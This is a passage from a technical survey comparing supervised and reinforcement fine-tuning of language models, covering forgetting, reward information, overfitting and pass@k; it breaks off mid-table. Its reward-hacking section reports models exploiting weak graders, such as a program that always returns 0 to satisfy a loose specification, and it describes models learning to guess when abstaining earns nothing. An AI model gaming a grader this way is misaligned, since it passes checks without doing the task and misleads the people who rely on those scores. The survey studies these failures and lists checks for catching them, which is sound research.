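This result also seems to conflict with the oracle experiment, where labels in proportion to the original network's right answers worked best. The results may differ because the digit network had only ten possible outputs. Five responses are a tiny sample of everything a language model could write, and two passes over them can make it favour those particular texts. The high KL values in the second column fit this explanation. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then didn't reach the same score on the new task, even after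 ten passes.

Chen and colleagues had the model write new responses at the start of each training pass, then ran SFT on the correct ones. With two Qwen models, this reached about the same accuracy as ordinary SFT or better, with little or no forgetting. The method repeats rejection sampling several times and needs only final answers as labels.

They also tested REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare an attempt with others for the same problem. Models trained with it forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO in most cases, but learned much less. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. GRPO's comparisons between attempts therefore seem to help a model learn the new task more than they help it keep old abilities.

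### Where the KL rule breaks down

Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. Pooling tasks probably weakened it, because KL values on Countdown are far higher than on MMLU. But higher KL did not reliably mean more forgetting within tasks either. In four of the six rows of the table, the SFT run with the higher KL forgot less. KL distinguishes GRPO from SFT well, but it is a poor predictor of which SFT data set will cause more forgetting.

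Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task is the wrong measure of forgetting, because forgetting depends on how much a model's behaviour changes on old tasks. The change on a new task predicts this well only if the tasks are similar. They also suspect that earlier studies used tasks already covered in the models' pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five visual tasks released in 2025, with 1,400 to 8,000 training problems each. Its average over 11 other scores fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with SFT and to 53.1 with GRPO, so RFT led to less forgetting than SFT but did not prevent it.

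An average score can also hide a large loss on one skill. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with reinforcement learning on one visual task at a time. The average over other tests stayed flat, but accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67% of its original value while science and reasoning scores rose. They reduced the worst losses to under 10% by penalising changes in the model's predictions on strings of random tokens. In four text-only models, forgetting was small even without the penalty, so this may be less of a problem for models that reason in text.

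Training a model on its own attempts can still cause forgetting, because the model gets no further training on the kinds of answers it stops producing. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and used them for SFT. Training on them in their original order caused substantially more forgetting than training on them in shuffled order. Mixing old successes back into reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting.

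### Retention is not transfer

All these experiments measure retention, which is different from transfer to new tasks. A model that training leaves unchanged has a KL divergence of zero and perfect retention, but it has learned nothing to transfer. So although a small change may explain why RFT preserves old skills, it can't by itself explain why training on maths improved programming in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

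*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* tries to explain transfer by examining the internals of models trained with SFT and RFT on the same maths data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT but only to 76.1 after RFT.

The researchers compared the models with a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that describes two models' internal activations using one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a weight for each model. If the fine-tuned model's share of the combined weight is about 0.5, both models use the feature, and if it is close to 1, only the fine-tuned model does. Under both methods, the base and fine-tuned models had most features in common. SFT also created many features with a share above 0.8 and nearly eliminated some of the base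 model's features, while RFT did little of either. SFT's new features appeared early and stayed, whereas the most distinctive RFT features kept changing until late in training.

To find features behind transfer, the researchers took questions from five tests outside maths that the base model got wrong and the RFT model got right. They selected the features that were more active in the RFT model on all five tests, which left 50 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Switching these off made the RFT models lose 14% to 46% of the newly correct answers, depending on the model and test. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the answers.

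These effects are less impressive than they look. The questions have four or five options, and the base model had answered all of them wrong. Any disturbance that made it pick a different option at random would correct a quarter to a third of its answers, and half of the ten results are no better than that. The features had similar effects on two further tests, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Repeating the intervention with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

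### Leaving out the hard problems

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also credit selective updates in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, but unlike Lai and colleagues, they use them to explain why RFT does better on out-of-distribution tests. GRPO learns only from problems of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on problems of every difficulty.

They tested this with SFT alone, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. In one task, the model had to name the object in a photograph, and the label was a single word with no reasoning. After a short warm-up on 400 examples, the model tried each of 10,000 photographs eight times. They sorted the photographs into easy (all attempts right), medium (some right) and hard (all wrong), and trained on equal numbers from each group. The table shows accuracy for the 7B model. ImageNet has the same kind of photographs as the training set, ImageNet-R has drawings and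 other artistic depictions of objects, and ImageNet-A has unusually difficult photographs.

| SFT data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on hard examples improved performance on ordinary photographs as much as training on medium ones, but it lowered the score on artistic versions by 14 points. The differences were much smaller in a second task, locating objects from a description. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples generalises better than reinforcement learning.

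This account overlaps with the one about KL. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, training it to always give that answer requires a KL divergence of at least ln(100) = 4.6 nats from the original model, so hard examples also force the largest changes. Some hard photographs may have wrong or ambiguous labels, and training on those would do damage for a different reason. Selection can't fully explain forgetting, since Chen and colleagues' models forgot a lot after SFT on problems they could already solve.

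### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

A gentler option than dropping hard examples is to change the SFT loss. Multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token counteracts SFT's strong push towards unlikely text:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{p}_t \,\log p_t$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*, and the bar means training treats the factor as a constant. The push on a token was proportional to 1 − *p* and is now proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so a token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its push and one with probability 0.01 keeps 1%. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues that corrects the SFT loss from a reinforcement-learning point of view.

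The reweighted loss gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but in an expert's solution these may be the drug names or legal terms that the model needs to learn. Reweighting should therefore suit tasks where the model already has the knowledge. The training text also stays fixed, so if fresh attempts are what prevents forgetting, reweighting can provide only part of the benefit.

### A teacher for the model's own attempts

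In on-policy distillation, the student still learns from its own fresh attempts, but a teacher model replaces the grader. The student writes a rollout, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is ln(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the values are 0.2 and 0.6, the signal is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. Each token gets its own signal, unlike in GRPO. These signals also cover the student's own mistakes, which do not appear in ordinary SFT data.

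In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student doesn't get that help and learns to write text to which the teacher assigns high probability. The model can then use an expert's solution as a hint without having to copy its wording.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) cites several papers on these methods, including *On-Policy Distillation* from Thinking Machines Lab and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) by Hübotter and colleagues. By November 2026, Lambert listed on-policy distillation, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning among the main stages of training after pretraining.

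But learning from one's own samples doesn't guarantee a small change, because the teacher may change the relative probabilities of right answers. For SDPO, a self-distillation method, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares the teacher with a model that has the same success rate but keeps the original proportions among right answers and among wrong ones. The teacher's KL(original ‖ new) is never lower than that model's, and the excess depends on how far the teacher's proportions differ from the original ones.

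In the example with two right answers, suppose the teacher has seen a solution that ends in B. It gives B a probability of 0.8 and A and the wrong answer 0.1 each, so it is right 90% of the time. A model that is right equally often but keeps the original ratio of A to B would give A 0.771, B 0.129 and the wrong answer 0.1. Its divergence from the original model is 0.15 nats, while the teacher's is 1.20. A grader that rewards A and B equally doesn't create this shift towards B.

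*Denser ≠ Better* concludes that such a mismatch causes additional forgetting, but it assumes that forgetting rises with KL. The extra forgetting is therefore less certain than the extra divergence, which follows mathematically. In Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, a higher KL often came with less forgetting.

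## How does each method overfit?

A model overfits when further training improves its results on the training data but not on new data. Under SFT, the model can memorise the wording of the given solutions. Under RFT, it can raise its score without learning the task, either by memorising the answers to the training problems or by learning to produce outputs that the grader wrongly scores as correct. Testing on new problems exposes memorised answers, but it may not expose a faulty grader, because the grader makes the same mistakes on new problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a model can overfit to bugs in a simulator or quirks in a benchmark's reward.

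The usual sign of overfitting in SFT is a gap between the loss on the training solutions and the loss on unseen ones. *Forking* (2026) reports that repeated training on a small, narrow collection of text can cause this gap. The gap isn't always harmful, though. A model that gives more probability to one wording gives less to other correct wordings, which raises the loss on unseen solutions even if its answers are still right, so accuracy on new problems is the better test.

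### How much information is in a reward?

One reason to expect RFT to memorise less is that a grader gives the model very little to memorise. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, September 2025) makes this argument to explain why reinforcement learning works just as well when it trains only a tiny set of added weights (LoRA) as when it trains the whole model.

Language-model data usually has a loss of around 1 bit per token, so a 500-token worked solution can supply about 500 bits in SFT. In RFT, each rollout contributes an update of the form

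$$g = A \,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where *A* is the advantage. The gradient depends only on what the model wrote, so the grader can affect the update only through *A*. With a right-or-wrong reward, that is at most one bit per rollout. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which gives 1 bit for *p* = 0.5, 0.29 bits for *p* = 0.05 and nothing for *p* = 0. One of the team's runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, so it could absorb at most 320,000 bits. Their smallest LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that.

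*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a toy version of this, in which a model has to memorise one number between 1 and *N*. In theory, the model needs about one training episode if it sees the number, and on the order of *N* if it only learns whether each guess was right. The results of 60 training runs matched this prediction. With *N* = 1,000, the number contains 10 bits of information, while feedback on a random guess provides 0.011 bits on average.

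*sft v rl* (2025) collects researchers' replies to the argument. Rishabh Agarwal pointed out that a rare success should change the model more than a common one. A one-in-a-million success provides 20 bits of information and a one-in-ten success 3.3, but because such successes are rare, the average per rollout can't exceed one bit. Susan Zhang objected that the one-bit limit applies only when the whole response gets a single right-or-wrong reward, and that rewards for intermediate steps would raise it. Schulman's team accepts that models could learn more per episode from other kinds of reinforcement learning.

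RFT also takes many rollouts per problem, so over a whole run on a small data set, the maximum information it can supply is about the same as for SFT. In the earlier example with 100 problems, the 40,000 attempts could supply up to 40,000 bits, while 100 worked solutions of 500 tokens each contain about 50,000 bits.

But the labels also limit how much information training can provide, because repeated attempts at one problem are all graded against the same answer. A label for a four-option question contains 2 bits, so 100 of them contain 200 bits however often the model tries. In the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, the label contained roughly 10 bits, about as much as a three-digit number. Although the model attempted the problem two million times, nearly everything it gained must have come from knowledge and habits it already had.

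RFT can still overfit. The model never sees an expert's solution, so it can't memorise the wording, but it can easily memorise 200 bits of answers. The limit on information also doesn't restrict how far the weights can move. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewards decided by a coin toss, which contain no information about the right answers, changed a model's MATH500 score by 21 points.

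*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that the few bits in a reward are more useful because they all concern success at the task. Most of the bits in a worked solution concern its exact wording. The essay says this is why SFT on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. The results of Hou and colleagues partly contradict that, since SFT matched RFT when it had as many solutions as RFT had rollouts. Still, the distinction helps explain how SFT can overfit to the wording of its training solutions.

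### A stress test of supervised fine-tuning

Wording that a model could memorise does not always lead to worse scores. For *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on their 20,480 long maths solutions under four schedules, each more aggressive than the last:

| Passes | Learning rate | Change in learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00005 | Falls gradually | Broad improvement |
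| 16 | 0.00005 | Falls gradually | Most scores steady or still rising |
| 16 | 0.00005 | None | Some scores outside maths fell late in training |
| 16 | 0.0001 | None | Scores fell broadly, including in maths |

Doubling the number of passes did little harm by itself. Clear damage appeared only when the learning rate also stayed high. This damage doesn't prove the model memorised the solutions, because large updates late in training can degrade a model in other ways.

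Response length was a useful warning sign. In the main run, responses shortened as scores recovered, but under the most aggressive schedule they started to lengthen again as scores fell. Long responses can therefore mean too little training or too much, so the warning sign is a rise in length after a decline. Length is easy to measure and needs no labels.

All four schedules used the full training set, so the test doesn't show how many passes a model can make over 100 solutions before it overfits. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 10 solutions for 20 passes and its scores still rose, which suggests that training on a small set need not harm a model immediately. However, both experiments started from base models. A reasoning model has less to gain from such training, so overfitting may appear sooner.

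### Held-out curves in reinforcement fine-tuning

RFT on a large set of problems can overfit without visibly lowering accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set, about 7,500 competition problems with final answers. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its score on the new problems in MATH500 stayed near 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems it solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts grew from 16% to 64%, so later passes mostly trained the model on problems it could already solve. It also solved fewer new problems when given many attempts.

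*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used fewer problems, with 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. It trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its formal specification. A verified program earned 1 point and one that only compiled earned 0.1, so nobody had to supply solutions.

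| Step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The training and validation rewards were almost equal at step 430 and far apart 70 steps later. Tan reads this as overfitting, which is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The drop in validation reward corresponds to about 11 tasks, and the peak is the highest of about 100 checks, so luck probably inflated the peak. Each training figure apparently comes from a single batch of 16 tasks, so it can easily vary by 0.1.

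Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, went down to 100 problems. They started with Qwen3-4B, which can already reason at length, and trained it with GRPO on three kinds of computer-generated problem: counting, graphs and positions on a grid. Programs computed the answers. An easy set contained only problems that most of ten language models could solve, and a mixed set also had harder ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

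| Task and training set | No training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Training on 100 problems roughly doubled accuracy on the grid task. On the counting task, 100 mixed problems worked as well as 500 easy ones, but 100 easy problems left the model worse than before training. In that run, validation reward reached 0.89 at step 150 and fell to 0.59 by step 300. The validation set had only about ten problems, a tenth of the training set, so the curve alone would be weak evidence, but the fall on the separate test of 200 problems is more convincing.

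The decline was probably a breakdown in training rather than memorisation. Gradients rose to more than 850 times their normal size while it happened. Bauer and colleagues suggest that variety in difficulty can make up for a small training set, but they ran each configuration only once, so the failed run may have been due to chance.

### Eight problems

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest curves for very small training sets in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained several models with GRPO on between 8 and 2,048 problems with reference answers, keeping only problems that the starting model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. The table shows the results for 8 maths problems. Training reward counts as levelled off when it first reaches 99% of its maximum, and gains up to that step are in percentage points.

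| Starting model | Reward levelled off at step | Gain on MATH500 | Gain on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama learned to solve the training problems fastest but improved least on new ones, so a training reward that quickly reaches its maximum can be a bad sign. Rahman and colleagues used another language model as a judge and found that many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't support them, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Llama needed at least 512 training problems for meaningful gains. Qwen's MATH500 scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the training problems, which makes the contrast between the two models less certain.

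In another experiment, more relevant to reasoning models, they gave the base version of Llama-3.2-3B SFT on long worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems, then RFT on 8 problems. Its training reward took longer to level off and its scores on new problems improved. SFT on only the final write-ups of the same solutions didn't help. Extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths, combined with the long solutions, produced the largest gains. A model that already reasons at length may therefore be less likely to memorise a handful of answers, though the evidence is from one small model in one subject.

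### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with four options. Each guess has a 25% chance of earning the reward, and a group of 8 rollouts has a 90% chance of containing both right and wrong answers, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. If two guesses are right, every token in those two rollouts gets an advantage of +1.73, including any bad argument that came before the right letter. Across many questions these updates tend to cancel out, because the same bad arguments also lead to wrong letters. But if the model is trained on one question repeatedly, the same letter is rewarded each time and the model can memorise it. With 1,000 plausible numerical answers instead of four options, 8 random guesses would include the right one only 0.8% of the time.

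A grader that gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" also encourages guessing. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual questions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On questions that the models all attempted, their accuracy was about the same (17.4% and 17.1%). A model trained with SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 left 76 unanswered, so this overconfidence isn't specific to RFT.

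### Skewed labels

Suppose that 90 of 100 training scans are harmless and 10 show a tumour. A model that always answers "harmless" scores 90%. Once it gives that answer in every rollout, GRPO can't correct it, because all the rollouts in a group get the same reward. SFT on the same labels may also favour the common answer, but the ten tumour labels would still push the model away from always giving it in every pass through the data.

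Wrong labels are especially harmful when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model was trained on labels taken entirely from the starting model's own errors. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with clean data, but its accuracy got worse. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the labels in sets of 2,048 problems with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at maths with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Llama's training reward was nearly the same in every case, so it could not be used to detect the bad labels.

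### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. One of Tan's tasks was a packing problem whose formal specification required only that the result be zero or more. The model wrote a program that always returns 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it. In another task, the specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, so the model just called it.

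Tan found these shortcuts in logged outputs from five validation tasks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.581 they explain. Because the validation tasks had the same flaws as the training tasks, the validation curve couldn't reveal them. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 that were well specified and hard enough. In a new run on 919 of these, held-out reward reached only 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Training reward fell too, so this second decline was not overfitting.

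*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured reward hacking by scoring every rollout with an exact grader while training on a faulty one. In 150 steps, the faulty grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact grader instead raised the true score to 0.871. The hacked model's answers cited more and more features, but their word count stayed normal, so checking response length would not have exposed the problem.

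### When the grader is too strict

A stricter grader is harder to exploit but can leave the model with little to learn from. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can already reason before answering, to look up facts in Wikipedia. They trained on up to one pass through MuSiQue, a collection of questions with reference answers, and compared three rewards with three runs each. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven tests after at most 180 steps:

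| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.092 |
| Exact match only | 0.271 |
| Overlap with the words of the answer | 0.305 |
| Word overlap, with at least 0.1 for a well-formed answer | 0.307 |

The model trained with the exact-match reward seems to have learned too little rather than overfitted. It scored worst on exact match itself, and on the harder questions it failed to finish 23% of its attempts, compared with 13% and 5% for the other two models. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched exactly, so at least 77% of groups of 5 would have contained no success and given no signal. Jayadas and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the poor exact-match score but didn't record how often it happened.

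The ranking of the rewards isn't settled. The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 27, but it overtook one of the others when training continued in the longest set. Partial credit has a drawback. In that same set, the reward with the 0.1 minimum produced the highest training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact answers during training, because it also gave credit for well-formed wrong answers.

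### Checks for overfitting

Both methods need problems that the model never trains on, ideally split into one set for choosing when to stop and another for the final score. Jayadas and colleagues chose their checkpoints on the same tests they reported, which makes all their scores somewhat too high. Small test sets also make scores imprecise. A score of 50% on 20 held-out examples has a standard error of 11 points, so someone who holds out 20 of 100 labelled examples can detect only large changes. Verma reports that the ranking from a 36-example test changed when the test grew to 500 examples.

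Verma also describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases he recommends checking the components of the reward separately and looking at what the model actually does. The other checks depend on the method:

| Method | Problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Memorised wording | Track accuracy on new problems as well as the loss on unseen solutions |
| SFT | Overly aggressive training | Look for responses that lengthen again after getting shorter, and for falling scores in other subjects |
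| RFT | Memorised answers | Compare training reward with accuracy on new problems, especially if the reward reaches its ceiling quickly |
| RFT | Lucky guesses | Shuffle or remove the answer options, and read whether the reasoning supports the answer |
| RFT | Skewed labels | Compare the model with one that always gives the most common answer, and report accuracy for each label |
| RFT | Reward hacking | Have a person or a stricter grader score a sample of high-reward rollouts |
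| RFT | Too strict a grader | Count the groups in which every rollout gets the same reward |

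## What if the model never finds a right answer by itself?

RFT stalls when every attempt fails, which is why OpenAI's guide required some initial success. A success rate just above zero is hardly better. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, the chance that a group of 8 rollouts contains a right answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^8 \approx 0.008$$

With a right-or-wrong grader, the other 99.2% of groups give GRPO no signal. Over 50 passes through 100 such problems, the model would make 40,000 attempts and get about 40 right.

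| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% |

Sampling more attempts per problem helps, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs almost 700 for an even chance of at least one success. Each success makes the next one more likely, so a run can show no progress for a long time and then speed up. Multiple-choice tasks like those in OpenRFT mostly avoid the problem, because the model can get some answers right by guessing.

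### More ability or more reliability?

If RFT can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, it may never take the model beyond its existing abilities. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

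*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in many published models. Its maths comparisons started from base models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the RFT versions had trained on GSM8K and the MATH training set with only final answers as labels. These versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar in programming, where one starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was already a reasoning model.

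With so many attempts, some right answers will be lucky, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, but pass@256 fell. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained by SFT on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model however many attempts both had.

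This is good evidence that ordinary RFT mostly makes existing ability more reliable. It doesn't rule out RFT doing more, because the base models could already solve most of these problems given enough attempts, which left little new to learn.

### Longer training and partial credit

One reply is that the runs were too short or the rewards too coarse. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and improved it on letter puzzles that it had done badly on before training. Sun and colleagues ran their own test in a programming language they invented, so the model could not have seen it before. Programs in this language sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of problems, with 742 for training and 100 for testing, the starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, never wrote a correct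 program in 128 attempts per problem.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, RFT with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct, and then the rate jumped to nearly 100%.

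The flat stretch probably included some correct programs. Each step contained 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce one about every 13 steps. Partial credit apparently moved the model from no successes to a few, which were enough for it to learn from. This failed on a harder family of problems, where the model never produced a correct program.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on rules for shortening strings, a task in which a program could check every step. They then gave it RFT with a reward only for reaching the right final symbol. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During RFT it learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step, although no training example had shown this. On the hardest two of five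 levels, the model solved none of 32 problems before RFT, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but afterwards it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, apparently because it also copied the invalid steps in successful attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar main result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. In the string task, though, the hard problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit into 256 tokens, so the model may have learned a shorter way to do something it could already do with more tokens.

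### Combining known skills

RFT can also teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual functions that transform strings, then used RFT on problems that combined them. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than those in training. The ability also carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced neither the new combinations nor the transfer.

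In a blog post on the experiment, Yuan and colleagues report that the RFT problems had to involve combinations, because RFT on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) describes the same limit in maths, where models that did well on two skills separately after RFT usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues also argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k.

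Evidence from 2026 is less favourable to RFT alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained by RFT on chains of three to five sub-problems improved only if earlier SFT had included some two-part chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RFT alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. SFT on combinations of functions reached about 40%, and RFT then raised this to about 50%. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) started from a model that had seen only one-step programs in SFT. The model wrote no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks, and GRPO did not teach it to solve them.

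Whether the model ever succeeded during training probably explains the conflict with Yuan and colleagues. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some versions could perform each step reliably but still did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of SFT on combined steps led to the first successes, and RFT then improved performance substantially.

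Whether this counts as new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. A success rate of 1 in 100,000 is useless in practice, and raising it to 90% is a large gain even if the starting model could in principle have written the same solution.

### Twenty solutions at a time

A few worked solutions may be enough to produce those first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt its training problems up to 256 times. They then picked 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it. They trained the model briefly with SFT on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then with GRPO on a larger set that had only answers. They did this three times, so each model trained on about 60 worked solutions.

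Across five starting models, this raised pass@256 on three maths tests by an average of 9.8 points, while plain RFT lowered it by an average of 0.5. The effect of plain RFT varied widely between models. Going by the scores for individual tests, it lowered pass@256 by about 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it by about 14 for Qwen3-8B, so it does not always narrow what a model can solve.

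One starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was a reasoning model. Its average pass@256 rose from 35.0 to 36.9 with plain RFT and to 40.8 with the worked solutions. But before training it had solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, which is implausibly low for such a model. Perhaps the test cut off its answers or failed to parse them, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish its answers.

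### FEST: 128 random solutions

Cai and colleagues had to find the right problems and then get solutions to them. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, assume that nobody can supply solutions on demand and only a random batch is available. They applied their method, FEST, to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using a collection of about 46,000 maths problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. They kept the worked solutions to 128 of these problems and used only the final answers to the rest.

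FEST runs GRPO on the answer-only problems and adds a second loss for the 128:

$$L_E = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r^+ - r^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *r*⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the worked solution since the start of training, *r*⁻ is the same for one of the model's own attempts, and β is a small constant. The loss has three components:

- a supervised signal, which makes the worked solution more likely
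- an on-policy signal, which makes the model's own attempt less likely
- a decaying weight, which reduces both pushes as the gap between *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ grows

The weight is σ(β(*r*⁻ − *r*⁺)), where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the changes in the log-probability of the worked solution and of the attempt since training began. Both changes are zero at the start, so the weight is 0.5. With β = 0.01, it falls to 0.05 once *r*⁺ exceeds *r*⁻ by 300 nats, which is only 0.1 nats per token for a solution of 3,000 tokens. This decay matters because the training goes over the same 128 problems 600 times.

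This version is called FEST-DPO, after the preference-training method it builds on. A second version, FEST-GRPO, replaces the on-policy part with a GRPO loss so that the two losses have similar strength.

The table shows averages over six maths tests. ReLIFT and HPT switch between SFT and reinforcement learning, LUFFY mixes the two in a fixed ratio, and CHORD weights the SFT loss by token probability. All four had the same 128 worked solutions.

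| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answers only | 39.8 | 59.7 |
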